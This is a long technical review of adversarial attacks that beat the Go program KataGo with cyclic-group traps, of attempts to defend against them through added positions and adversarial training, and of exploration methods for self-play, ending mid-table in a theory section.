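| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
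|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic group | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a cyclic group, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones. This sacrifice makes sense only if KataGo can then capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids that recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues found this especially strange because KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Even without superko, the sacrifice would have gained nothing.

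The team found this attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary, before it specialized in cyclic groups. The result suggests that KataGo has other weaknesses that an adversary can miss once it has found a reliable one. The gift attack is less serious than the cyclic trap because it loses most of its power above about 1,000 visits. After the team reported it, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the fault had gone unnoticed through years of self-play and public use.

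In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to the training data. By May, the newer cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The newer cyclic adversary's win rate fell faster than the original cyclic adversary's had after December 2022.

Another adversary, trained against the May 2024 network, then won with a larger, elongated loop. The team started from the 2023 adversary and needed about a quarter as much additional compute as they had spent on the cyclic adversary for the December network. They trained it against at most 1,024 visits, but it won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

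The new adversary also did better against the December network than the adversary trained against that network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27%. The May network was therefore not necessarily easier to beat than the December one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversary happened to learn a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks fit this explanation. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the narrow form, but won on the third attempt with the larger loop, at 4,096 visits.

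### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand requires someone to collect and select them first. Tseng and colleagues also tried an automatic method, in which KataGo played whole games against an adversary during training. They started with the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They repeated this nine times.

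During training, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. KataGo learned only from its own moves in the games against the adversary, so those games supplied about a tenth of the policy data, still a far larger share than in the official run. They also covered the whole path into the trap, including the moves that a game begun from a set start position skips.

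In every round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the current adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably in part because the training window was large enough to hold games from all previous rounds. But the adversary trained after the ninth round won 59% of games against the final KataGo network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its total training took 26% as much compute as that network's.

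All the adversaries in the series captured cyclic groups, but they differed in where they built the loop, how large it was and how they arranged the stones inside it. Some used a tiny inner group, others a large one or one with several kos. A human player could defend against all of them by capturing the inner group before the loop was in danger. KataGo learned to answer each version it faced, but what it learned did not reliably work against the next.

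The training did make KataGo harder to beat when it used a large search. A separate adversary, which had never played the networks from the earlier rounds, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues warn against reading too much into that drop, because adversaries sometimes stall for a long time and then improve suddenly.

The final adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's official December 2023 network, which it had never played in training. The two victims had trained on different sets of attacks, one made by hand and the other generated automatically, but both were still vulnerable to the same attack.

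The added protection weakened the network in normal games. At 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network beat the final one in 66% of games. The attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defensive training. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the remaining gap in the network's defenses, but finding them would have to take much less compute.

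To keep the software simple, the team turned off KataGo's random openings, forked games, handicap games and random komi in this experiment. Some older games with that variety were still in the training data, but all the new ones lacked it. The experiment therefore can't show whether KataGo would have learned a more general defence if it had trained against adversaries and on varied positions together.

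### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the official run continued to train on blind spots after that, so the win rates above don't apply directly to current networks. Both times Wu added positions from a known attack to the training, that attack's win rate collapsed, so the older adversaries would probably do badly now. A proper test of current networks would need a newly trained adversary, and each time the team trained one against an updated network, it learned to win.

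KataGo's release notes from April 2025 to *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) list no new defence against cyclic groups, but they describe several changes that bear on blind spots. Since April 2025, self-play has recorded the predicted result and score after every move the search examines, including moves it rejects. Earlier training data kept only the number of visits to those moves. When the developers introduced the new records, the networks did not yet learn from them, but the developers expected the records to be useful for research.

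In October 2025, the developers added an optional memory to KataGo for analysing games. If KataGo finds a move it had overlooked while a user explores a variation, it can use that finding when the user returns to an earlier position. This helps with blind spots during analysis but doesn't change the network.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a much-publicized match against KataGo in July 2026. 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, reports that he lost the first game and won the next two. Shin started with a two-stone handicap, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger to settle a large part of the board early, then protected the lead and won by four and a half points. The result is strong under those conditions, but it came from holding on to an advantage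 rather than luring KataGo into a position it misjudged.

The largest recent change to KataGo's network is support for transformers, the design behind large language models. The May 2026 release added experimental training for them, and a later release that summer made transformer networks available to users. KataGo had reached version 1.18.1 by late August. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis based on KataGo, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against adversaries. Tseng and colleagues had already used a cyclic attack to beat a transformer-based Go program of their own, so the new design may not be enough to remove the weakness.

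## 2022–2026: starting games from many different positions

KataGo's developers chose many of its start positions by hand, often after someone had found a weakness. A program can also collect its own start positions by saving positions from its games and starting later games from them. Researchers call the choice of where practice games begin "search control".

Trudeau and Bowling took the idea from two methods in other areas of reinforcement learning. Go-Explore, by Ecoffet and colleagues, stores situations from high-scoring attempts at a task and returns to them to look for higher scores. It set records in the very difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge. Exploring Restart Distributions, by Tavakoli and colleagues, starts some practice runs from stored situations, chosen either at random or with a preference for those whose values the program had predicted badly.

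### Go-Exploit

Go-Exploit is Trudeau and Bowling's version for AlphaZero. It keeps an archive of positions, which at first holds only the normal opening position. Each game starts from the normal opening with probability λ, and otherwise from a position drawn uniformly at random from the archive. The program then plays as AlphaZero does, with root noise on every turn and sampled moves for the first few turns after the starting position. The best λ for 9×9 Go was 0.1, so nine games in ten began from the archive.

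Trudeau and Bowling tried two ways of filling the archive. Go-Exploit Visited States saves the positions that occur in the program's games. Go-Exploit Search States runs separate games from the normal opening and saves every position the search examines, including those reached by moves the program rejected.

Rare positions stay rare when start positions are drawn uniformly from past games. In the 9×9 tests, each learning step added 4,096 positions to the archive and started about 130 games from it. With an archive of the latest million positions, a position that occurred once had about a 3% chance of becoming a start position before newer ones replaced it. The larger change is that sampled moves now occur throughout the game, because when a game begins at move 40, the program samples the next move or two.

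### How much the archive helped

Trudeau and Bowling compared Go-Exploit with AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. They tuned each method's settings separately, then trained each method 30 times.

| Measure | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against AlphaZero in 9×9 Go, a third of the way through | | 75–80% |
| Wins against AlphaZero in 9×9 Go, at the end | | 64–67% |
| Wins against AlphaZero in Connect Four, at the end | | 59–64% |
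| Error of the value estimate on visited positions, 9×9 Go | 0.29 | 0.21–0.24 |
| Error of the value estimate on searched positions, 9×9 Go | 0.24 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Games per learning step, 9×9 Go | 75 | at least 147 |

The ranges cover four variants of Go-Exploit, which differ in how they fill and empty the archive. In 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit's lead over AlphaZero shrank as training went on. Both methods ended with similar win rates against a plain tree-search program, so Go-Exploit's main advantage was faster learning.

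Part of the gain may come from having more game results. A game that starts halfway through is shorter, so the same number of training positions contains about twice as many independent results. The other likely cause is a greater variety of positions. In Connect Four, AlphaZero sampled its first ten moves, and the number of distinct positions at each depth starts to fall sharply at depth 10. In 9×9 Go the number stays fairly level, yet Go-Exploit gained more there than in Connect Four, so variety late in the game can't be the whole explanation.

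Trudeau and Bowling measured the value errors against the results of each program's own games, which they started from the normal opening. A program with a lower error predicts its own results better but does not necessarily evaluate the positions correctly.

They also tested KataGo's random openings, its branching, and both together in the same AlphaZero code, again with 30 runs each. In Connect Four, all three versions learned slightly faster than plain AlphaZero but clearly more slowly than Go-Exploit. Adding branching to Go-Exploit made no difference, but adding KataGo's mixture of fast and full searches helped, as did adding forced visits with target pruning. However, a Connect Four position has at most seven legal moves, so these results are weak evidence about finding one neglected move among hundreds on a 19×19 board.

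Results from late in a game can also be more reliable. In *Expediting Self-Play Learning in AlphaZero-Style Game-Playing Agents*, Björnsson, Jónsson and Jónsson observed that a search near the end of a game soon finds the right moves, even with a poor network, so they gave early moves very little search at first. In the first round of their Connect Four training, their formula gave roughly the first 21 moves the minimum of 20 search passes, and only moves after about the 31st got more than 300. The larger searches then spread towards the opening over 100 rounds. This sped up learning considerably, although every game still began from the normal position.

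### Choosing positions the program predicted badly

Go-Exploit spends many games on positions that the program already plays well. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (RGSC) prefers positions after which the program's estimates turned out wrong. For a position at turn t of a game that ends at turn T with result z, the regret is

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\bigl(V(s_i) - z\bigr)^2$$

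where V(s_i) is the search's value for the move it chose at turn i. If the program holds an estimate of +0.9 until the end and then loses, the regret is 3.61. If it wins, the regret is 0.01.

Positions that appeared only in the search have no game result, so RGSC trains an extra part of the network to rank positions by likely regret. After each game, it considers the highest-ranked position for a buffer of 100 positions. Half of games start from the buffer. The chance of drawing a position grows with the tenth power of its regret, so a position with twice the regret is about a thousand times as likely to be drawn. After each replay, the program averages the stored regret with the new value, and positions it has mastered gradually drop out.

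The table gives RGSC's final lead in Elo points.

| Game | Lead over AlphaZero | Lead over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 |

By these figures, Go-Exploit finished behind AlphaZero in Go and Hex, whereas Trudeau and Bowling found it about 100 to 120 points ahead in 9×9 Go. The RGSC team found that Go-Exploit led early but then lost its advantage, and suggests that sampling starting positions uniformly yields fewer useful ones as the program improves. The team ran each experiment only twice and used the same general settings for all three methods, so it remains unclear from the two studies how Go-Exploit compares with AlphaZero after long training. Against outside programs, Go-Exploit did slightly better than AlphaZero in all three games.

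RGSC also improved a network that ordinary training had stopped improving. A strong 9×9 network won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same depth. After further training with RGSC it won 78.2%, compared with 70.2% after further training with AlphaZero and 69.2% with Go-Exploit. The ranking adds about 3% to the computation needed to train a network of that size. It added about 25% for the small networks in the table, and the comparison by number of positions does not include this extra computation.

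One example gives evidence that the network learns a general lesson from a start position. In a 9×9 position from the buffer, White can win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first inside the disputed area loses stones. White's win rate from this position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds of training. From a different position with the same structure, it rose from 47% to 85%. The evidence is limited to this one pair of positions on a small board.

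The regret measure misses errors that both sides share. If both wrongly treat a group as safe, neither attacks it and the favourite wins. The regret is then close to zero, so the position never enters the buffer.

Braun's 2026 chess program combines several of these ideas. Half its games begin after zero to eight random legal moves, so only about one game in 18 starts from the normal position. The other half restart from an archived position that was still undecided and had several plausible moves, and begin with one of those moves that the earlier game didn't play. The program picks 30% of the archived positions uniformly at random. When picking the rest, it favours positions where the search strongly corrected the network's value estimate. Braun didn't measure the effect of the restarts separately.

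*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) trains a chess program that plays without search. Its first batch of games begins after up to 60 random full moves, so that the batch covers every phase of play. Every later game starts from the normal position, because the designers wanted the training data to match the positions the program reaches in its own play.

### Forced openings in Hex

An archive holds only positions the program played or searched, so it shares the program's biases. A developer can avoid this by listing the start positions in advance. *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero* (Daliri, 2022) did this for Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Daliri's programs, built with DeepMind's open-source game library OpenSpiel, beat ordinary tree-search opponents but often lost to a stronger one after unusual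 moves.

Daliri listed every legal sequence of one, two or three opening moves: 44,136 on a 6×6 board and 254,080 on an 8×8 board. Each training game began with one of these sequences at random, and the program played normally from there. Good and bad opening moves appeared equally often, so the program had to learn to exploit the bad ones.

Daliri measured progress on 200 positions on the 6×6 board and 500 on the 8×8 board for which a solver had proved the winning moves. The score is the share of positions in which the program picks a winning move. On the 6×6 board, in the second half of training, the programs with forced openings scored 13 to 18 percentage points higher than the ordinary one with Black to play, and 9 to 16 points higher with White to play. Some eventually solved every position. On the 8×8 board with Black to play, the ordinary program peaked at 48%. The programs with one-move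 and three-move openings reached 73% and 72%, but the one with two-move openings reached only 55%.

Daliri trained one program per setting, so the differences between opening lengths may be due to chance. The gain over ordinary training is more convincing, because it appeared on both boards and the test compares moves with proven answers. But the test positions came from games involving a strong program, so they don't show how the trained programs handle the strangest positions.

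The method doesn't scale well. On a 19×19 Go board there are about 47 million ways to play the first three moves, eleven times the number of games in KataGo's 2019 run. Even a complete list would cover only those three moves, and a cyclic trap takes more than a hundred moves.

### Replacing Dirichlet noise

Start positions determine where a search takes place, but the search can still overlook the right move. DeepMind researchers Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) returned to this problem in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, drops Dirichlet noise because a search with it can choose worse moves, on average, than the network alone.

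The paper illustrates the danger with an example of three moves. The network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Choosing at random by these probabilities earns 0.2 on average, while a two-pass search that tries only the two likeliest moves earns 0. Dirichlet noise would sometimes make the search try the third move, but would not guarantee it.

Gumbel AlphaZero instead draws a set of different moves, with likelier moves more likely to be in it. It adds a random number g(a), from a distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, to the logarithm of each move's prior and keeps the moves with the highest sums. Suppose it keeps 16 moves and has 200 search passes. It gives each of the 16 about three visits, drops the worse half, gives the remaining eight about six more each, and continues until two moves are left. At each stage it ranks the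 moves by

$$g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(q(a))$$

where q(a) is the move's average value in the search and σ increases with it. The program then plays the winner. The researchers prove that this choice is on average at least as good as a draw from the network's own probabilities, provided that the search evaluates the moves correctly.

The draw still includes some unlikely moves. If the network gives ten moves 9.9% each and spreads the last 1% evenly over 240 others, a set of 16 nearly always contains the ten likely moves and six of the others. Each of the 240 then has about a 2.5% chance of being included, close to the 3% chance that AlphaZero's noise picks a given Go move. A move that the network rated a tenth as likely as the rest of the 240 would be included only about a tenth as often, whereas Dirichlet noise is equally likely to pick any move.

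Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the policy target. It assigns untried moves an estimate of the position's average value, then calculates the target from the priors and values of all moves, so untried moves no longer receive a target of zero. An untried move therefore keeps its prior odds against any searched move of average value, but those odds can fall sharply against a slightly better move. With the paper's settings and 46 visits to the leading move, a searched move whose value is 0.1 above average has its odds against an untried move multiplied by about 15,000.

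The new method matched earlier programs in Go and chess and did much better when the search was very short, with as few as two passes. The researchers found that AlphaZero already works well with long searches. Their guarantee depends on correct values, so it doesn't cover a position in which the network assigns wrong values to everything that follows.

Unverzagt (2023), in *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, restored Dirichlet noise when training Gumbel MuZero, a related program that also learns the rules for itself, to play tic-tac-toe. The program made about 3.6 times fewer bad decisions with the noise than without it. Unverzagt argues that noise keeps the program from settling on one of several equally good moves and never seeing what follows the others, which is similar to the reason for KataGo's root policy temperature.

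A second change had a much larger effect. Unverzagt's program begins each training game with unusually random moves and switches to normal play at a random turn. Positions after the switch get the game's result as their value target, while earlier positions keep the network's existing estimate, so the random moves don't distort the targets. After 1,000 rounds of training, the average number of bad decisions over all possible positions was 0.8, compared with 340 under ordinary training. Unlike Go-Exploit, the method works even when a program can't start a game from an arbitrary position.

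The attack on KataGo prompted this work, but Unverzagt doesn't claim to have solved that problem. Random moves can reach every position in tic-tac-toe, but in Go they almost never produce anything as specific as a cyclic trap.

### Searching for an opponent's mistakes

AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, so in self-play neither side tries to set traps. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes this assumption. When the opponent is to move, the search runs normally for a small number of visits, then freezes the distribution of those visits across moves. From then on, it draws the opponent's replies in those proportions, even if deeper search shows that one of them is a blunder.

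The program therefore favours moves that take more than a few visits to refute. The adversary that beat KataGo in 2022 searched in a similar way, drawing KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy prior. In Joshi's version, the program looks for moves that a weaker copy of itself would answer badly.

One test used queen odds chess, where one side starts without its queen. With 800 search passes, the new search won 58% of its games from the weaker side, and the ordinary search won 35%. With 20,000 passes, the new search rose to 82%, while the ordinary search fell to 25% because searching deeper led it to choose moves based on better replies than its opponent would find.

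In normal chess, Joshi played 100 self-play games at each of several visit limits, with 1,000 passes per move. With a very high limit, most games were similar and ended in draws. With a limit of about five, decisive games became roughly as common as draws, and the games contained many more sacrifices, trapped pieces and unusual balances of material. From a quick look through the games, Joshi estimates that interesting positions were 20 to 30 times as frequent. Under conditions suitable for producing training data, play was up to 70 Elo points stronger than with the ordinary search.

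Joshi suggests that training on such games could make a program harder to attack. It would give the network many more examples of positions whose evaluation changes after a deeper search. But the same network supplies both the shallow and the deep evaluations. If it misjudges a cyclic group at every depth, nothing steers the search towards one.

### The 9×9 network and its opening books

For KataGo's specialized 9×9 network of 2023, developers chose starting positions for their difficulty. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, these included large trees of positions that the main networks had seriously misjudged.

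The developers had run into those errors while building opening books, which are stored trees of analysed moves. According to KataGo's *Opening Books* page, they spent a few months in early 2023 on a first set of 9×9 books, but the evaluations weren't good enough in many important variations. About three months of extra training on a few home graphics processors produced a network that handled most of them. Such training takes little compute on small boards because games are short and the same number of visits looks further ahead. As the network specialized, it lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes.

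To explore more moves for the books, the developers ban the top move the search finds in a position and search again, so all the visits go to the alternatives. For the 9×9 books, they used up to 500,000 visits at a time. This ensures that the search thoroughly examines moves that noise would give few visits or none, and the developers found it extremely effective at correcting blind spots.

It also revealed that some lines on the 8×8 board were lost, even though they had still looked drawn after millions of visits. In February 2026, the developers made the 9×9 books about 70% larger, which resolved various blind spots and changed the evaluation of some lines, several moves into the game, from a draw to a win or a loss. The books correct the analysis only for positions they contain, and the network's own evaluations stay the same unless someone trains it on those positions.

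### The missing test against adversaries

Trudeau and Bowling tested Go-Exploit against AlphaZero, other variants of Go-Exploit and a plain tree-search program. The RGSC team tested against AlphaZero, KataGo and established Othello and Hex programs. All of these opponents were built to play well, and none was trained to exploit the particular program it faced, so it is unknown whether an automatic archive makes a program harder to trap.

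The closest evidence comes from KataGo, which still lost to newly trained adversaries after its developers added starting positions taken directly from attacks to its training. Those positions at least exposed the network to what an opponent could force. An archive that the program fills from its own play would contain such a position only if the program had already reached it.

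## 2023–2026: explanations of why added variety did not prevent the attacks

The adversary that beat KataGo in 2022 took more than a hundred moves to build its trap, while the departures from normal play in KataGo's training are short and unrelated to one another. KataGo draws fresh noise for each full search and uses none in its fast searches. Its side branches last 1.33 moves on average, and after an early fork both players return to normal play. Its training data therefore includes many positions that are one mistake away from ordinary play, but few in which one player has followed a single strange plan for a long time.

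### How far random moves can carry a game

Suppose a plan needs ten successive odd moves, and the program plays each of them 1% of the time. The chance of all ten is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

KataGo's 2019 run had 4.2 million games. Wu reports about 241 million training samples, mostly from the quarter of turns with a full search, so the games had roughly a billion turns. Even if the plan could begin on any turn, it would occur once in about 100 billion runs of that size.

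This calculation understates the chance of the trap arising, because many of an adversary's moves are ordinary. KataGo also creates much of the trap position itself by surrounding a weak group, which is normally good play. If the trap needed only three unusual moves, its probability would be one in a million, and it would occur about a thousand times in a billion turns.

The calculation also counts only one sequence. Ten stones can be played in 3.6 million different orders, and a loop can form in many places and shapes. Counting all those orders and a thousand such variants raises the expected number of occurrences in the 2019 run from 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.04. The moves also aren't independent. Once a strange stone is on the board, a second one next to it may be the natural continuation, with a prior far above 1%. Random moves are therefore very unlikely to produce one exact plan, but they may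 occasionally produce the same general kind of position.

Results on smaller boards fit the idea that distance matters. Tseng and colleagues found that their adversaries' characteristic attacks worked only above a certain board size, which ranged from 11×11 for the most successful adversaries to 15×15 for the least. Small boards have shorter plans and far fewer positions to cover. But they also have less room for a large loop, and the adversaries had trained mostly on 19×19, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

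### Rare positions and a rule that usually works

Wu gave a different explanation in early 2023, in online comments signed "polytope". Cyclic groups arise in normal games, but large ones whose safety is in doubt probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case appears only every few years. At that rate, at most about 4,200 games in KataGo's 2019 run would have contained one, so self-play had included such positions, but very rarely.

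To judge whether a group is safe, the network must estimate its liberties. Wu suggests that the network learned to add them up along connected stones, a simple method that fails when a group forms a large loop. This method would work in more than 99.9% of cases. One that also handled large loops would be harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, do not cause this failure because they are very common and easy to recognize.

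The better rule would barely lower the average training error, by the measure used earlier for KataGo's predictions. If KataGo gives itself a 99% chance of winning, its error is 4.6 when it loses and 0.01 when it wins. Suppose one training position in 10,000 contains a loop that the network misjudges this badly. Correcting all of them would lower the average error by about 0.0005. A change that lowered the error by only 0.001 in every position would reduce the average twice as much.

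Wu supported the argument with edited positions. KataGo consistently misevaluated a surrounding group that linked back to itself, but evaluated similar groups correctly when the loop was open, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. After two months of training that included cyclic positions, KataGo's predictions for many of them had changed dramatically and were still improving. Wu was more than 70% confident that the type of network and the shortage of examples were the main reasons for the weakness, though the details might be wrong.

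The shortage of examples explains why training on so few games from new positions stopped the original adversary. These games initially made up 0.08% of the total, close to Wu's upper limit for how often such groups arise naturally. The natural rate was therefore probably far below that limit, as Wu inferred, or the program learned more from each added game because it began with the trap already under way.

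A shortage of examples explains the later defeats less well. In the nine-round experiment, games against adversaries supplied about a tenth of KataGo's policy data, yet the next adversary won with another loop. Loops were no longer rare in that data, although each round showed only a few forms of them. A shortage can still be the cause if the network needs many different kinds of loop, but then counting the positions that contain loops is a poor measure of how well the data covers them.

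### Results that confirm a mistake

More examples help only if they come with the right results. Suppose the network rates a doomed loop as safe. The attacking side uses the same network, so it plays elsewhere instead of attacking. The loop survives, its owner wins, and the game enters the training data as evidence that the loop was safe.

If the attacker captures the loop by accident in 2% of these games, the average value target for its owner is

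$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-1) = 0.96$$

With correct play, the value would be −1. A network that learns 0.96 predicts its own games accurately, so training doesn't correct the error. Ten times as many games would only estimate the same wrong number more precisely. Side positions have the same problem because their value targets come from the search's own estimate.

Self-play can still correct such errors by working backwards from the capture. When the capture is a few moves away, the search finds it and the attacker carries it out. The network learns from those results, so a later search can detect the danger a few moves earlier. Each step backwards requires enough games that reach the right stage, so correction is slow when loops are rare.

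KataGo's training on the added cyclic positions suggests that this process works once the positions are common. Wu supplied the positions without results, and KataGo played both sides, yet the original adversary soon stopped winning. Some positions came with hints, which may have helped. The training on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a clearer example because KataGo received no moves or judgments with the positions. It still learned to handle a formation that earlier versions had badly misjudged.

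Shared errors therefore persist most where the positions are rare or the capture is too far ahead for the search to find. Tseng and colleagues found possible evidence of this when they started an adversary from a copy of the 2022 KataGo network. Its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which time their other adversaries had made clear progress.

The copy was a much better Go player than the adversaries that succeeded, and it trained specifically to beat KataGo. But it began with KataGo's evaluation of the loops as safe, which may have kept it from attacking them. It might have succeeded if the team had continued the run.

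### Playing only against itself

In self-play, a program's opponent is always about as strong as the program and has the same blind spots. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this discourages exploration and leaves the program in a local equilibrium, where small changes in play don't help even though a very different plan would win.

Self-play would reward a cyclic trap if one side carried it out, but the self-play search assumes the opponent will choose the replies that look best after further search. For most of the trap, KataGo can still save its stones with a simple move. If the search finds that move, it rejects the trap, even if the opponent would miss the move in the actual game. The adversary's search avoids this problem by drawing the replies from KataGo's own policy prior. Both sides also keep learning in self-play, so a trick that works against only one version of the network soon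 stops being useful.

There are theoretical reasons to expect self-play to resist attacks better. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No opponent can exploit a player at such an equilibrium. In fictitious play, one of these versions, each player repeatedly works out the best reply to the average of the opponent's past strategies.

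KataGo's training doesn't meet that condition, because each round makes a small improvement to the program's current way of playing without separately searching for the strategy that would beat it most often. Such a search takes a lot of compute. Training the 2022 adversary took about a tenth as much compute as KataGo's whole training, and it found only one effective strategy, which wasn't necessarily the best.

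Some researchers had also expected strong players to fall into a consistent order, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. KataGo is an exception because it beats professionals but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that self-play removes some weaknesses while others appear. In tests without search, an adversary that beat KataGo's 2022 network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Another adversary that exploited the early version did poorly against both later ones. The weakness to the first adversary therefore appeared during training and lasted for most of it.

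The nine-round experiment trained KataGo against an opponent that played very differently, but this did not prevent the attacks. However, KataGo met only one adversary in each round, and all of them descended from the original. Both research teams suggest training with a whole population of players, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft II, or using methods designed to reach an equilibrium directly, as DeepMind did for the board game Stratego. They did not try either approach in Go, so it remains unclear how much a wider range of opponents would help.

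### The network's design

The rest of Wu's explanation concerns the convolutional network that KataGo used at the time. Most layers of such a network update each point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information from farther away therefore has to pass from point to point through many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

If a stone receives a count of three liberties from the stones to its east and has one liberty of its own, it can pass a count of four to the west. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a loop, the count can travel around and add the same liberties again, which makes the group look safer than it is.

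The hard part is learning a rule that recognizes when a count has returned to its starting point. The distance that information can travel through the network is probably not the obstacle. The largest network in the 2019 run had 20 blocks with two convolutional layers each, so information could cross a 19×19 board about twice. Wu had also added global pooling, which gives the network averages and maximum values from the whole board.

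Miscounted liberties may not fully explain the failures. The 2019 network's inputs marked stones with one, two or three liberties. If later versions kept these inputs, they received the correct count once a loop was nearly captured, yet KataGo's confidence often collapsed only one move before the capture. The network may also misjudge the loop's eyes or who will win a race to capture.

To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals for a cyclic position and an almost identical one in which the loop was open. The signals were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training on cyclic positions had changed these channels in much the same way as opening the loop did. The network therefore responded to the loop internally, and the added training seems to have changed that response.

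### A transformer with the same weakness

Tseng and colleagues tested the design explanation by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of 2×2 points. Each layer can pass information between any two patches, so information no longer has to travel from neighbour to neighbour.

The team kept KataGo's inputs and output layers and trained the transformer only on games played by transformers, so it couldn't copy a convolutional network's mistakes. The settings were close to KataGo's example self-play settings, but without the collection of custom start positions. After the equivalent of 563 days of computing on one graphics processor, the 16-layer network played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

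An adversary then beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a cyclic group. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The team also trained a smaller convolutional network under similar settings. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that attack didn't depend on something specific to transformers.

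Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and they became easier to exploit as they grew stronger at normal play. At equal strength, the transformer was slightly less vulnerable than the convolutional network, so its design may have helped a little.

The experiment shows that passing information between neighbours isn't necessary for the weakness to occur. It doesn't rule out a shortage of examples as a cause, since both networks learned from self-play in which large loops were presumably rare. A transformer could also learn a shortcut that works for nearly all groups, even if it differs from the one Wu describes.

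Tseng and colleagues tested one transformer and don't rule out that a much deeper one, or another kind of network, would avoid the problem. They doubt that a few more layers would be enough, because their transformer was still vulnerable on a 13×13 board and misjudged a hand-made cyclic position on an 11×11 board. They also mention a network combining convolutional and transformer layers, which handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still made mistakes.

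The attack, including the training of the original adversary, used about 4.7 times as much compute as training the transformer. The extra training against the transformer took 409 processor-days, about three quarters of what the transformer's own training had used. A transformer trained for as long as KataGo might be harder to beat, although nothing in the trend during this run suggests that it would be.

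### What theory requires of the starting positions

Theory also suggests that the range of positions covered in training matters. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) studies methods that improve a program's play step by step using imperfect estimates. If training measures success only from the normal starting position, it gives almost no weight to better play in unlikely positions, even when the program needs that improvement to play well overall. Kakade and Langford therefore assume that the trainer can choose a broader set of starting positions, which they call a restart distribution.

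Later work measures how well the starting positions fit the ones that matter. If d*(s) is the share of time that optimal play spends in position s, and μ(s) is that position's share of the training starts, the mismatch is

$$M = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

The guarantee weakens as M grows, because the bound multiplies M by the average error left after training. If optimal play spends 1% of its time in a position that makes up one in a million starts, M is at least 10,000. With an average error of 0.001, the bound then permits a loss of 10, which is far more than the difference of 2 between winning and losing, so the guarantee is not useful.

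*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that M is finite only if the starting distribution gives some weight to every position that matters. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) explains that the constant in such a guarantee is small when the starting positions closely match those that optimal play visits. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) states the same requirement for these methods.

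Starting from every position equally often would make M finite, but M could be as large as the number of positions, which is about 10¹⁷² in Go, so the guarantee would be useless in practice. Useful starting positions have to concentrate on the ones that matter, and a trainer may not know which those are until someone has exploited them.

These results concern a single decision-maker. Two-player games need broader coverage, as Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove for learning from a fixed set of data. The data must cover what happens when either player departs from optimal play while the other sticks to it. In their example, each player has two moves, and the first player wants the highest payoff while the second wants the lowest:

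| First player's move | Second player chooses b₁ | Second player chooses b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
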